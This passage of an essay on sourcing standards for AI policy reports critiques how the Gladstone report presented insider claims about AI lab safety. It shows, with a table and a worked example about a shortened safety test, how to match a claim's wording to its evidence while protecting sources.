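Gladstone could have avoided several of these problems without revealing anything about its sources. The most important step is to count insiders separately from officials, academics and other experts, and explain how the researcher found them and how many declined. RAND does part of this in its study of lab security by describing its methods and admitting that it reached few current employees.

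For each claim, the report should also give both the number of insiders interviewed and the number asked about that subject. If it says only that three of 40 insiders mentioned poor containment, readers will assume that the other 37 were satisfied. But the interviewer may have raised the subject with only five people, three of whom were worried.

The wording should then match the support. The examples in this table come from the Gladstone statements that the press quoted.

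| Support for the claim | Wording it can justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A record that the writer has checked | "The company ended the test early" | None |
| Several people who saw it and did not get it from each other | "Four engineers at two companies said ..." | Perhaps the warnings about security, if "many" staff spoke independently |
| One person who saw it | "One person who worked on the test said ..." | Perhaps the expert on gamed tests, depending on what the expert saw |
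| One person's opinion | "One employee considered ..." | The "lax approach to safety" |
| A forecast | "We asked seven people for the chance of X by a given date, and they answered ..." | The estimates of 4% to 20% |

Insiders' opinions belong in a policy report, because an experienced engineer's opinion of a safety plan is useful. The writer has to mark them as opinions and make clear whose words they are. "Lax," for example, was Gladstone's word, and the employee might have chosen a milder or harsher one. It is usually better to print what the employee saw that led to the opinion.

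Companies should have a chance to reply, but this is awkward when naming the company would expose the source. Gladstone named neither the company nor the source, so all four labs came under suspicion and none could answer a specific allegation. A researcher can ask every company the same question, such as whether anyone there has trained a model on the questions from a safety test, and publish all the answers. This doesn't reveal which company prompted the question. Refusals are worth publishing too, with the date of the request and how long the company had to respond.

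The report should also state what kind of information it leaves out, who decided to remove it, and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR does when a company redacts its findings. It should disclose whether the writer has made a job title less specific or combined two sources' accounts. Because most officials read only the summary, someone who did not write it should compare each of its claims with the evidence in the main text. The unqualified statement about security in Gladstone's 2023 summary would have been more accurate if Gladstone had stated whose judgment it was.

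Here is a weak sentence from an imaginary report:

> Insiders at leading AI labs confirm that companies routinely rush safety tests to meet launch dates.

Suppose the researcher's notes support only the following:

> We interviewed 14 current and former employees of three companies. Nine had worked on safety tests, and we asked all nine whether a launch date had ever cut a test short. Three said yes. All three work for the same company and described the same launch. Two saw the test end early, and the third heard about it from a colleague. A schedule we have seen shows that the test ended six days before the planned date but gives no reason. We asked all three companies the same question. One replied that it had ended a test early because the remaining tasks repeated earlier ones, and the other two did not answer. We have left out the name of the model to protect our sources.

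The weak sentence made one launch at one company sound like routine practice across the industry, and "confirm" implied that the researcher had checked why the test finished early. An official reading the longer version would also know to request the company's record of who ended the test and why. In the summary, the writer could shorten it to "Three employees of one company said that a launch date cut a safety test short; the company gives a different reason."

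Even this version may identify the sources if only a few people ran the test. The writer could replace the details about the two eyewitnesses with "at least one of the three had direct knowledge". That slightly understates the evidence, which is reasonable in order to protect the sources.
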